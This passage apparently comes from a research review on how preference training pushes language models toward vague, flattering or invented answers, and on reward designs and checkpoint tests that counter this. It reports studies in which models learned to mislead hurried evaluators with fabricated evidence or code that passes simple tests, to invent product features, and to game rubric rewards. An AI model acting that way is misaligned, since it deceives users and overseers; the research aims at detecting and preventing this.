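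Weasel words increased the most on both of these tests but the least in the shop, possibly because a salesperson can invent a feature for a television, while someone answering a question about immigration or a conspiracy theory has no such easy promise to make. A model that has learned to please customers may fall back on "many people believe" instead. This would fit the earlier argument that vagueness has a particular advantage on contested topics, but Liang and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

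They also counted weasel words in the political answers of five finished models from 2024. On questions of political opinion, the share of answers with weasel words ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o mini. They did not compare these models with earlier versions, so preference training may or may not be responsible. Developers may also want a model to avoid taking sides on such questions, and the judge may have counted some honest hedges as weasel words.

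Instructions alone can have a similar effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini to reason step by step before answering, empty rhetoric on BullshitEval rose by more than 20 points. When they told it to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, empty rhetoric rose by 16 points and unverified claims by 26. So if a chatbot's answers become emptier, the cause may be a change in its instructions rather than its training.

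### How much the shop can tell us

Counts of weasel words are the least reliable part of the evidence. The people who labeled a sample of answers barely agreed about weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict on them 83% of the time, but most of the answers had the same label, and its agreement beyond chance was only 0.21 out of 1. It did much better on unverified claims, at 0.80. The judge always matched the participants on answers where at least 80% of them agreed with one another.

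In a follow-up, Liang and colleagues showed the judge's verdicts and reasons to people, who agreed with about 90% of them. That figure could overstate the judge's accuracy, because people may accept a reasonable explanation for a verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. The fall in honest admissions doesn't depend on these verdicts, because for that result the judge only had to classify the chatbot's answer as yes, no or uncertain.

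The setting limits the conclusions more than the labels do. The two chatbots were small even when Liang and colleagues trained them, and both are now far behind the best models. In the shop, sellers have every reason to exaggerate, and customers can't find out in time. Since a language model played the customers, the experiment can't show that human raters would reward the same answers.

The *PRISM-X* study gives some idea of how well a language model can stand in for people. When GPT-4o simulated the participants, it rewarded specificity and flattery about as much as they did. But when it read a participant's own conversations, it picked the same favorite model as that participant only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same models agreed on the favorite 69% of the time. A simulated customer may therefore match people's general tastes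 but predict a particular customer's choices poorly. Llama 3.1 may also simulate people differently from GPT-4o.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people who, unlike the customers in the shop, could check what they were told but had little time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program worked, and they could run it.

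The researchers trained the story model with either a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena or a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they gave the reward for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
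|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, although the models were rarely more accurate. The story model learned to support its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The program model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass people's simple tests but fail in harder cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

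An invented quotation is highly specific, and a reader with enough time could look for it in the story. The results suggest that a model under pressure to convince a hurried reader may add false detail, as the trained chatbot did when it invented a quick-start button, rather than give a vague answer.

However, the experiment has a serious problem. A 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the story model was given only a short opening section of each story during training. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 87% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct.

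When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. It had apparently learned to give that letter regardless of the question and then argue for it.

The critics repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer Llama model, the full stories and an instruction to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To find out how much the missing information mattered, they put back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance. It had fallen in the original setup, but the critics didn't test whether the newer model or the instruction to reason explained the difference.

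Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people in practice often judge answers without reading everything relevant, and that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't read everything either. The critics answered that those judges had other help in deciding what was true, and that the original paper hadn't mentioned the restrictions. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment greatly exaggerates how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

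The critique is convincing about the story task, at least with the general reward model, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally give it the document. The critique is less conclusive about the rest. The critics didn't repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows how persuasive the retrained model's remaining mistakes would be. They also didn't retrain the program model, although they found that the original setup had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

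The two versions of the story experiment help explain the results from the shop. When the reward model couldn't check the answers, training produced persuasive arguments but no gain in accuracy. When both the reward model and the model being trained had the story, training made the answers more accurate. In the earlier model of a single rater, this corresponds to giving credit for details the rater can confirm. A developer who wants specific, true answers may therefore get more from giving the judge better information than from penalizing vague language.

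### How often current models guess

The models in all of these experiments are small, and developers rarely publish comparisons of their best models before and after preference training. The closest evidence on current models concerns what they do when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including many that even strong models get wrong. The company that runs it reports a "hallucination rate":

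rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

The formula excludes correct answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one has a rate of 59% and the other 4%, the first answered about 24 of the remaining 40 questions incorrectly and declined about 16, while the second answered about 2 incorrectly and declined about 38.

These rates are realistic. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' October results, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can have a high rate and still know a lot. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

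The rate measures willingness to guess, which is different from vagueness. Most wrong guesses on such a test are specific, such as the wrong name or year, so a model with a high rate is giving definite answers too often. A model with a low rate may be honest about what it doesn't know, but it could also be declining questions on which it had a good guess. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The test also doesn't cover advice, where a model can offer nothing but truisms without making a factual mistake.

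These figures also don't show that raters taught the models to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the scoring of most knowledge tests, which give credit for right answers and take nothing off for wrong ones. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train a model to attempt every question. The company's own index gives a model a lower score for a wrong answer than for admitting that it doesn't know. When the company introduced the index in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The wide gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon a year later suggests that developers now have a good deal of control over how readily a model guesses.

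## Correcting the reward and paying for specific claims

Most remedies for vagueness change the reward. Some repair a reward model that scores vague answers too high. Others replace raters' overall choices with a reward for particular qualities, such as true claims. The evidence that the repairs work comes almost entirely from reward models' scores. Researchers tested several remedies of the second kind by training a language model and examining its answers, which is a better guide to what users would see.

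### Retraining on pairs in which the vague answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove reward models' preference for vague overviews by training them further on 1,000 pairs in which the vague answer was the rejected one. To make such pairs, they took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer as a broad overview, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They trained separate copies of the models on similarly made pairs for each of the other four biases.

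The table shows how the reward models changed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Bias | Change in skew (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
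| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

The retrained models preferred the vague version in about 31% of pairs, down from 61%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. A single model retrained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness improved on all three. Its skew toward vagueness fell to 38.5%, and its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

The slight rise in disagreement on flattery could be chance. Or the reward models may already have chosen the agreeable version less often than people did, so retraining moved them further from people's choices. That might be an improvement, since the crowdworkers picked the agreeable version about half the time.

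The result for vagueness is large, but it may not carry over to other kinds of vague text. GPT-4o wrote the overviews in both the training and test pairs, following the same instruction. The reward models may have learned to recognize that style of overview, with its labels such as "Diverse Applications," rather than how little the claims rule out. A test on plain truisms would help settle this. Every new pair also trains the reward model to treat the vague answer as worse, which is wrong for questions that nobody can answer precisely. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the retrained reward models to train a language model, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

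### Subtracting a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues avoid retraining altogether by subtracting a bias from the reward model's internal activity, as they did for length. Before a reward model produces a score, it converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h. For hedging, the researchers averaged these lists over answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and again over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every answer before the model scores it:

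new h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far an answer lies in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. If h had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first tracked hedging, setting α = 1 would change them to 0 and 4. Two answers that differed only in the first number would then get the same score.

This correction greatly reduced the penalty for hedging. Afterwards, every model preferred the plain form on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged form where it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, while the similar correction for length lowered it to 69.3%.

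The strength of the correction, α, needs tuning for each model. Fein and colleagues also tried to make reward models favor the label "high confidence" only on questions they could answer. For one model, the correlation between the favored label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1, then fell to almost zero with α = 1.5. For another model, α = 1 lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

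Before any correction, the five reward models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right. Subtracting a direction for agreement could not reduce this flattery without drawbacks, such as making the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues did not try to correct for vagueness, which may be more like flattery than hedging. "I'm not entirely sure" is a hedge after any question, but whether "at least six months" is precise or evasive depends on the question. They also tested the corrected models only by scoring and selecting finished answers, which doesn't show what a language model would learn from being trained with them.

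### Why rewarding accuracy alone can favor saying little

Developers can check an answer's claims one by one and reward the true ones, instead of repairing a score learned from people's choices between whole answers. The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that are true. But a model can get perfect precision by making a single safe claim, and every further claim could lower that score.

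F1@K is a common way to reward completeness as well. Let S be the number of true claims, T the total number of claims, and K the number of true claims expected of a full answer:

precision = S/T

recall = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer has no true claims, its score is 0. With K = 10, three answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
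|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 claims true | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 10 claims true | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 15 of 30 claims true | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision alone ranks the two-claim answer first, while F1@10 ranks it last.

F1@K has at least two weaknesses as a reward for specificity. First, no single K suits every question. "Canberra" fully answers a question about Australia's capital, but as one true claim it scores only 0.18 with K = 10, so the reward encourages padding. Second, the formula counts true claims regardless of how much each one rules out, so ten truisms about exercise would get a perfect score with the same K.

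Third, it can reward guessing. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is above S/(T + K), half the current score. That threshold is 40% for the answer with 8 true claims out of 10 and 17% for the two-claim answer. A model trained on this reward should therefore learn to add details that are more likely false than true.

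### Training on precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also object to K, which they call semi-arbitrary. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 factual prompts with a reward that has three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μR

The first part is close to precision. The second grows with the number of true claims, but each additional one adds less. R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. To count claims, a program splits the answer into checkable statements, searches the web for each, and has a language model decide whether the results support it.

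The table gives averages over six tests of long factual answers. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
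| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone led the model to make slightly fewer claims in total, but more of them had support. The formula may have kept it from saying little, since dividing by T + 1 gives an answer with one true claim only 0.5, while an answer with fifty gets 0.98.

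When the reward covered precision and detail but not relevance, the model learned a different shortcut. Both measures improved, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Those facts would fit a question about any immigration attorney. This is very close to Barnum-style drift, and it came from a reward for checkable facts, with no rater involved.

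Adding the relevance reward raised the win rate above 50%. A higher weight on detail then added 15 supported claims per answer, but the win rate fell below 50% again. Precision barely changed, so the extra claims were about as reliable as the others, but the number of unsupported claims per answer still rose from 11 to 17.

"Unsupported" means that the search found no backing for a claim, so the claim may still be true. A little-known fact about Leon Wildes is harder to confirm online than a well-known fact about immigration law, so this kind of checking may itself favor general claims. Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers.

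*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as expected, a model trained to avoid errors learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers. The researchers then added a reward for answers that an AI judge found more informative than the original model's. The number of claims hardly rose, perhaps because the original answers had so many errors that the judge kept preferring the short ones. They also tried rewarding the number of claims as a fraction of the original model's, capped at 1, so that the model was penalized for losing detail but not rewarded for exceeding the original amount. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that combines a checklist of facts with a score from a preference reward model and a penalty for excessive length.

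### When the reward pays for invented detail

A reward that counts claims gives a truism as much credit as a specific detail. A developer could instead weight each true claim by its information in bits, but this strengthens the incentive to invent details. Based on the Wikidata counts used earlier, the claim that someone was born in London carries 9.2 bits, and the claim that they were born in England carries 6.5. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about London and a 95% chance of being right about England. The reward for each claim equals its bits, or zero if the checker catches it as false.

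| Share of false claims caught | Expected reward for "London" | Expected reward for "England" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The model does better by naming London unless the checker catches more than about 80% of false claims. A penalty for each false claim would lower that threshold, but a large penalty would bring back the incentive to say only what is safe.

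Fabricated detail is therefore the main risk of any reward for specificity, and the risk is greatest where claims are hard to check. A web search can often confirm a birthplace, but not that a particular startup has a 70% chance of failing, or that a sister will accept an apology if the user waits three days. The chatbots in the simulated shop learned to invent features because the customers couldn't check, and rewarding them for specific claims would probably have made the problem worse.

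### Making claims only as precise as the evidence allows

A developer can adjust each claim's precision to the model's knowledge instead of rewarding precision everywhere. Jiang and colleagues do this by asking a model the same question many times and measuring how much its answers agree.

Suppose a model answers a question about the year of Brexit 100 times, giving 2020 in 60 answers, 2016 in 25 and 2019 in 15. The method starts with the most common answer, 2020. It adds 2019 before 2016 because 2019 is closer to 2020, even though 2016 came up more often. This gives the claim "in 2019 or 2020," which covers 75 of the 100 answers. Adding 2016 gives "between 2016 and 2020," which covers all 100. A language model writes the claim for each set of answers.

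The remaining step is to decide what share of the sampled answers a claim must cover. The researchers use questions with known answers to find a threshold at which the error rate is statistically guaranteed to stay below a chosen limit. The model's answer would be "in 2019 or 2020" at a threshold of 70% and the wider range at 90%.

With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. However, the scoring did not penalize correct answers for being general, which limits what the comparison shows. The guarantee also covers only errors, so a very broad claim could satisfy it. A developer still has to decide how much vagueness to accept to avoid a mistake.

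A model may know some details in a long answer well and others poorly, so Huang and colleagues adjust each claim separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole answer. They cite evidence from Goren and colleagues that replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones can work better than deleting them. If these methods work well, they make some answers vaguer and leave well-supported ones unchanged. A blanket reward for specificity would instead discourage both "in Geneva" and "in 2019 or 2020" whenever the model could name a precise date.

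A model can also keep the precise claim and state how sure it is. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites finished answers so that the confidence they express better matches how often such answers are correct.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule rewards stated probabilities in such a way that honesty gets the highest expected score. One such rule measures the reward in bits. If b is the probability that an informed reader would already have given an event, and q is the probability the model states, the reward is

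log₂(q/b) if the event happens, and log₂((1 − q)/(1 − b)) if it doesn't.

If the true chance is p, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated chance q is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p and negative when q is above p, so stating the true chance maximizes the expected reward.

In the earlier example, one in five startups in the same position fails to raise more money, so b is 0.2. This startup's true chance of failing is 70%.

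| The model's statement | Expected reward (bits) |
|---|---|
| "There's a 70% chance that it will fail" | 0.8 |
| "There's a 95% chance that it will fail" | 0.4 |
| "There's a 20% chance, as for similar startups" | 0 |
| No forecast | 0 |

Under this rule, evasive answers and statements of common knowledge score zero, and exaggeration scores lower than honesty. If the model had no knowledge of this startup and the true chance was 20%, claiming 95% would lower its score by 2.8 bits on average. The rule rewards informative claims and penalizes invented ones, which neither precision nor F1@K does reliably. It would also counteract reward models' tendency to penalize every hedge, because "about 70%" scores higher than false certainty.

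Finding enough questions to use it on is difficult, because somebody has to learn what happened and the developer needs a reasonable estimate of b. Both are feasible for trivia, sports results or company failures, but much harder for advice about a quarrel.

### Checklists written for each prompt

A checklist, or rubric, can reward specific content even when a question has no single correct answer. For the user with bad knees who wants to get fit, it might include "recommends a low-impact activity" and "gives a weekly schedule." An AI judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the share of items met, weighted by importance. "Find an activity you enjoy" would meet neither item, so a good checklist makes it hard to score well with advice that suits everyone.

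Models can still exploit the checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on medical and science questions with checklists written by language models. On the medical questions, judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 85.8% of the time. The same kind of judges, comparing overall quality without the checklists, preferred the starting model's answers 78.4% of the time. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

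The checklists put too little weight on avoiding errors and other faults, which made up only 8.6% of the total. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Someone writing a checklist can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could go wrong.

The judge matters too. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge in training, the share of newly credited medical items that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%, while with a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Over a fifth of the mistaken credits came from accepting an answer that was on the right general topic but didn't make the precise claim required. A sentence about "managing joint health" might then pass for a recommendation to swim, which defeats the purpose of a specific checklist. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking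 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an AI judge's biases toward long or flattering answers can affect the reward even when the judge follows a checklist.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to fix this by combining the checklist score with a new measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, they divide one point of credit for each checklist item among the sentences that address it. If four sentences recommend swimming, each gets a quarter of a point. An AI judge sets how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. The reward is an average of precision and the checklist score that stays low if either one is low.

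They trained the same small Qwen model on medical questions. The table compares several rewards, with length relative to the starting model's answers.

| Reward | Checklist coverage | Sentences both correct and necessary | Win rate against starting model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Checklist only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Checklist with two general items on accuracy and padding | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
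| AI judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Checklist and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Adding "be accurate" and "don't pad" to the checklist barely helped, probably because two items carry little weight among many. Checking every sentence kept most of the gain in coverage and removed most of the extra length. This result is some of the best evidence that a reward can encourage content specific to the prompt without encouraging padding.

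But the win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One of the other methods that Ryu and colleagues tested beat the starting model 20.7% of the time under their main instructions and 88.6% under a different set. The combined reward did well under both, at 68.0% and 84.8%. The judges were all language models, so nobody knows whether patients or doctors would agree.

### Feedback after the outcome

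Raters usually judge advice before anyone knows how it turned out. Liang and colleagues propose asking for the rating after the customer in their simulated shop has bought something and learned whether it has the required feature. Since real outcomes can take a long time and cause harm, they use a language model to simulate the outcome.

When customers rate a chatbot immediately, it can raise its rating by making them too optimistic about a product. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, the chatbot's claims can't change whether, for example, a television turns out to have an 8K screen. Exaggerating therefore no longer raises the rating, even if the simulator sometimes gets the outcome wrong.

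The researchers again used simulated customers to train one version of Llama 3 8B on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after the outcome. They then tested both versions with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored each choice on the same scale as before, from −1 to 1, with 0 for buying nothing.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | Average value of the choice | Regret |
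|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice. The benefit also extended a little beyond shopping. On a separate test of flattery, where lower is better, the starting model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the other version scored 0.667.

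Unlike the repairs to reward models, this experiment measured what people did with a trained model's answers. It did not measure vagueness, though, and feedback collected later may not always reveal it. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if a vague answer had put them off a television that would have suited them. The method also works best when success is easy to define. It may take years to learn whether joining a startup was a good decision, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

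### Personal answers and the risk of flattery

Even with a better reward, a model can't reliably choose the right fitness plan for a user with bad knees if the prompt doesn't mention them. Distributional preference learning can flag such questions, but the model still needs the missing information. Gârbacea argues that models should learn each person's preferences instead of an average, and cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a set of personalization tests. A developer can put facts about the user into the prompt, train a small add-on to the model for each person, or give the reward model a description of the user. The gain may be smaller in open conversation, since people in the *PRISM-X* experiment rated the individually trained model barely above the one trained on everyone's ratings.

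A model can use the same information to infer what the user wants to hear, and short profiles increased inappropriate agreement in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Gârbacea discusses related dangers, including manipulation and filter bubbles, and proposes keeping safety rules the same for everyone while personalizing the rest.

Developers could treat accuracy the same way. Some personalized reward models already combine a part shared by all users with a part specific to each one. If accuracy belonged to the shared part, a profile could lead the model to mention the Pell Grant to a student from a low-income family, but the model would get no extra reward for telling that student that a weak application essay was excellent.

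## How to detect answers becoming generic

To find out how changing a reward affected the answers, a developer can save copies of the model at different points in training, called checkpoints, give each one the same prompts, and compare the answers on several measures. This is more informative than a higher win rate, because the judge may prefer vague answers. There seems to be no standard test for Barnum-style drift, so the developer has to combine established measures with new ones.

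| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Matching each answer to its prompt | Proposal, modeled on experiments that shuffle answers |
| Having users rate someone else's answer | Proposal, modeled on Forer's classroom experiment |
| Checkable claims, and the share that are true | Established |
| Claims per 100 words | Small change to an established measure |
| Hedges on right and wrong answers | Established counts, but a new way to compare checkpoints |
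| Similarity of answers across prompts | Established |
| Score of a constant reply | Established as an attack on benchmarks, but a new check for genericness |

### Which checkpoints to compare

To isolate the effect of preference training, the developer should compare the checkpoint just before it with the one just after. A comparison with the base model would also include the effects of earlier stages. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four models whose developers publish a checkpoint from every stage. Answers to the same prompt were already very similar once the models had learned to imitate example answers, and preference training made them only slightly more similar.

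The training data also affect when variety disappears. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same training stages with different data. One lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning to imitate examples and 4% in preference training. The other lost 38% and 23% in those same stages.

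### Matching answers to prompts

A generic answer would suit many similar prompts, so nobody could tell which of them it was meant for. To test for generic answers, the developer writes 20 sets of ten similar prompts. In one set, ten people with different salaries, savings and family obligations might ask whether to leave a job for a startup. Each checkpoint answers every prompt once. An AI judge then reads each answer alongside the ten prompts in its set and picks the prompt it belongs to. The judge would be right 10% of the time by guessing, and could do no better with a generic answer such as "Think about the long term."

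Before the judge sees an answer, a program should remove any text that repeats the prompt. Otherwise "Since you have four months of savings, think about the long term" would be easy to match to its prompt, even though the advice is generic. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) notes that adding "as a marketing expert" to a reply can make it count as personalized even if the rest is generic. The program would keep "The move would cut your pay by $15,000 a year", because the prompt gives the two salaries but not the difference. Removal will also damage some good answers, such as one explaining why four months of savings is too little, so it is worth reporting results with and without it.

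The ten prompts must differ in ways that should change the answer, so they can't be paraphrases of each other. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821 across 42 models, and answers to paraphrases of that prompt averaged 0.781. A judge could not reliably match such similar answers to their prompts, even if the answers were highly specific.

The developer can check a set of prompts by asking someone who knows the subject to write a specific answer to each one. The judge should match most of these answers to their prompts, and its accuracy should fall to about 10% when every prompt gets the same generic answer. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a similar check, which tests whether a matching procedure can by itself make answers look specific.

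Suppose the judge matches 164 of 200 answers (82%) before preference training and 128 of 200 (64%) afterwards. The fall is 18 points, with a standard error of

√(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points.

The 95% interval for the fall is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 9 to 27 points, so the fall is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. If the judge recognizes some answers and guesses the rest with a 10% chance of being right, it recognized 80% before training (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82) and 60% afterwards (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64).

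This calculation treats the two groups of answers as independent, although both checkpoints answered the same prompts. Counting the prompts whose result changed between checkpoints gives a more precise estimate. If the judge lost 50 matches and gained 14, the interval narrows to about 11 to 25 points. But answers within a set resemble one another, which can widen the interval. Recalculating the result many times with randomly chosen whole sets would account for this.

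The closest precedent comes from peer review. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on papers that human reviewers had already assessed. To test whether GPT-4's comments were generic, they swapped the comments between papers from the same journal and category. For papers in the *Nature* journals, the share of GPT-4's comments that overlapped with an individual reviewer's fell from 30.85% to 0.43% after the swap. For papers submitted to a machine learning conference, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%.

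GPT-4's comments were therefore mostly specific to the paper, though they could still be shallow. The researchers found that GPT-4 often asked for experiments on more datasets and struggled to criticize a method in depth. The matching test likewise shows whether an answer fits one prompt better than the others, but not whether the answer is good.

If a developer asks an LLM judge directly whether an answer is specific, the verdict can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five wordings of that question that people considered equivalent. Averaged over five judges, agreement between the wordings was 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Repeating the same wording, in a test covering several kinds of question, gave 0.89. Judges were generally more consistent on questions with firmer criteria, such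 as whether evidence supports an answer. Combining verdicts from several wordings also helped. The matching test has a known right answer, so the developer can at least see when a wording works badly.

### A human version of Forer's experiment

Forer gave every student the same sketch. A modern version of his experiment could give people an answer that a model wrote for somebody else. Users would submit real questions, and the researchers would pair people who had asked about similar things. Each person would read the answers to their own question and their partner's in random order, with repeated details removed from both. Because the researchers would tell each person that both answers were written for them, they would need ethical approval, would have to explain the deception afterwards, and should avoid urgent or medical questions.

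Participants would rate how well each answer fit their situation from 0 to 5, then mark whether each sentence applied to them, since Forer's students were more discriminating about single statements. The result of interest is the gap between the two answers:

| Checkpoint | Own answer | Partner's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| After preference training | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

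In this invented example, a satisfaction survey would show an improvement from 4.0 to 4.3. The small gap between people's ratings of their own answers and of answers written for someone else shows that the new answers suit other people almost as well. In the horoscope experiment by French and colleagues, ratings of the reader's own horoscope and a stranger's differed by only 0.02. Comparing the two ratings also removes some of the effect of flattery, because praise should raise both. In Lee's experiment, flattery made predictions seem more personal.

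Adding a third, deliberately generic answer would make the result easier to interpret. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies that compared generic donation appeals with appeals personalized for the right or wrong kind of reader. The wrongly personalized appeals consistently did worse than the other two, which suggests that people notice a mismatch. Correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one of the studies.

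*UXBench Pro* (2026) shows why the swapped answer matters. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred an answer written without a user profile 62.5% of the time. When they saw the user's real profile, this fell to 54.8%. Replacing the real profile with a scrambled one undid 57% of the change. So about 4.4 points of the 7.7-point drop came from the profile matching the user, and the other 3.3 or so appeared even with the wrong profile.

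AI judges may be poor substitutes for the participants. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges predicted whether users would like parts of a personalized research report, and none did better than always guessing the more common response.

### Counting claims and checking them

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is the most developed tool for counting claims. Much like the training reward designed by Chen and colleagues, it checks answers by searching the web for each verifiable claim. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims.

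VeriScore normally combines accuracy and completeness into F1@K, but a developer looking for drift should keep them apart, because a single number can hide opposite changes. One useful measure is the share of claims with support. Another is density:

claims per 100 words = 100 × verifiable claims / words

If an answer grows from 200 words to 300 and still makes 12 claims, its density falls from 6 claims per 100 words to 4. The total number of claims matters too, since the longer answer has lost no information.

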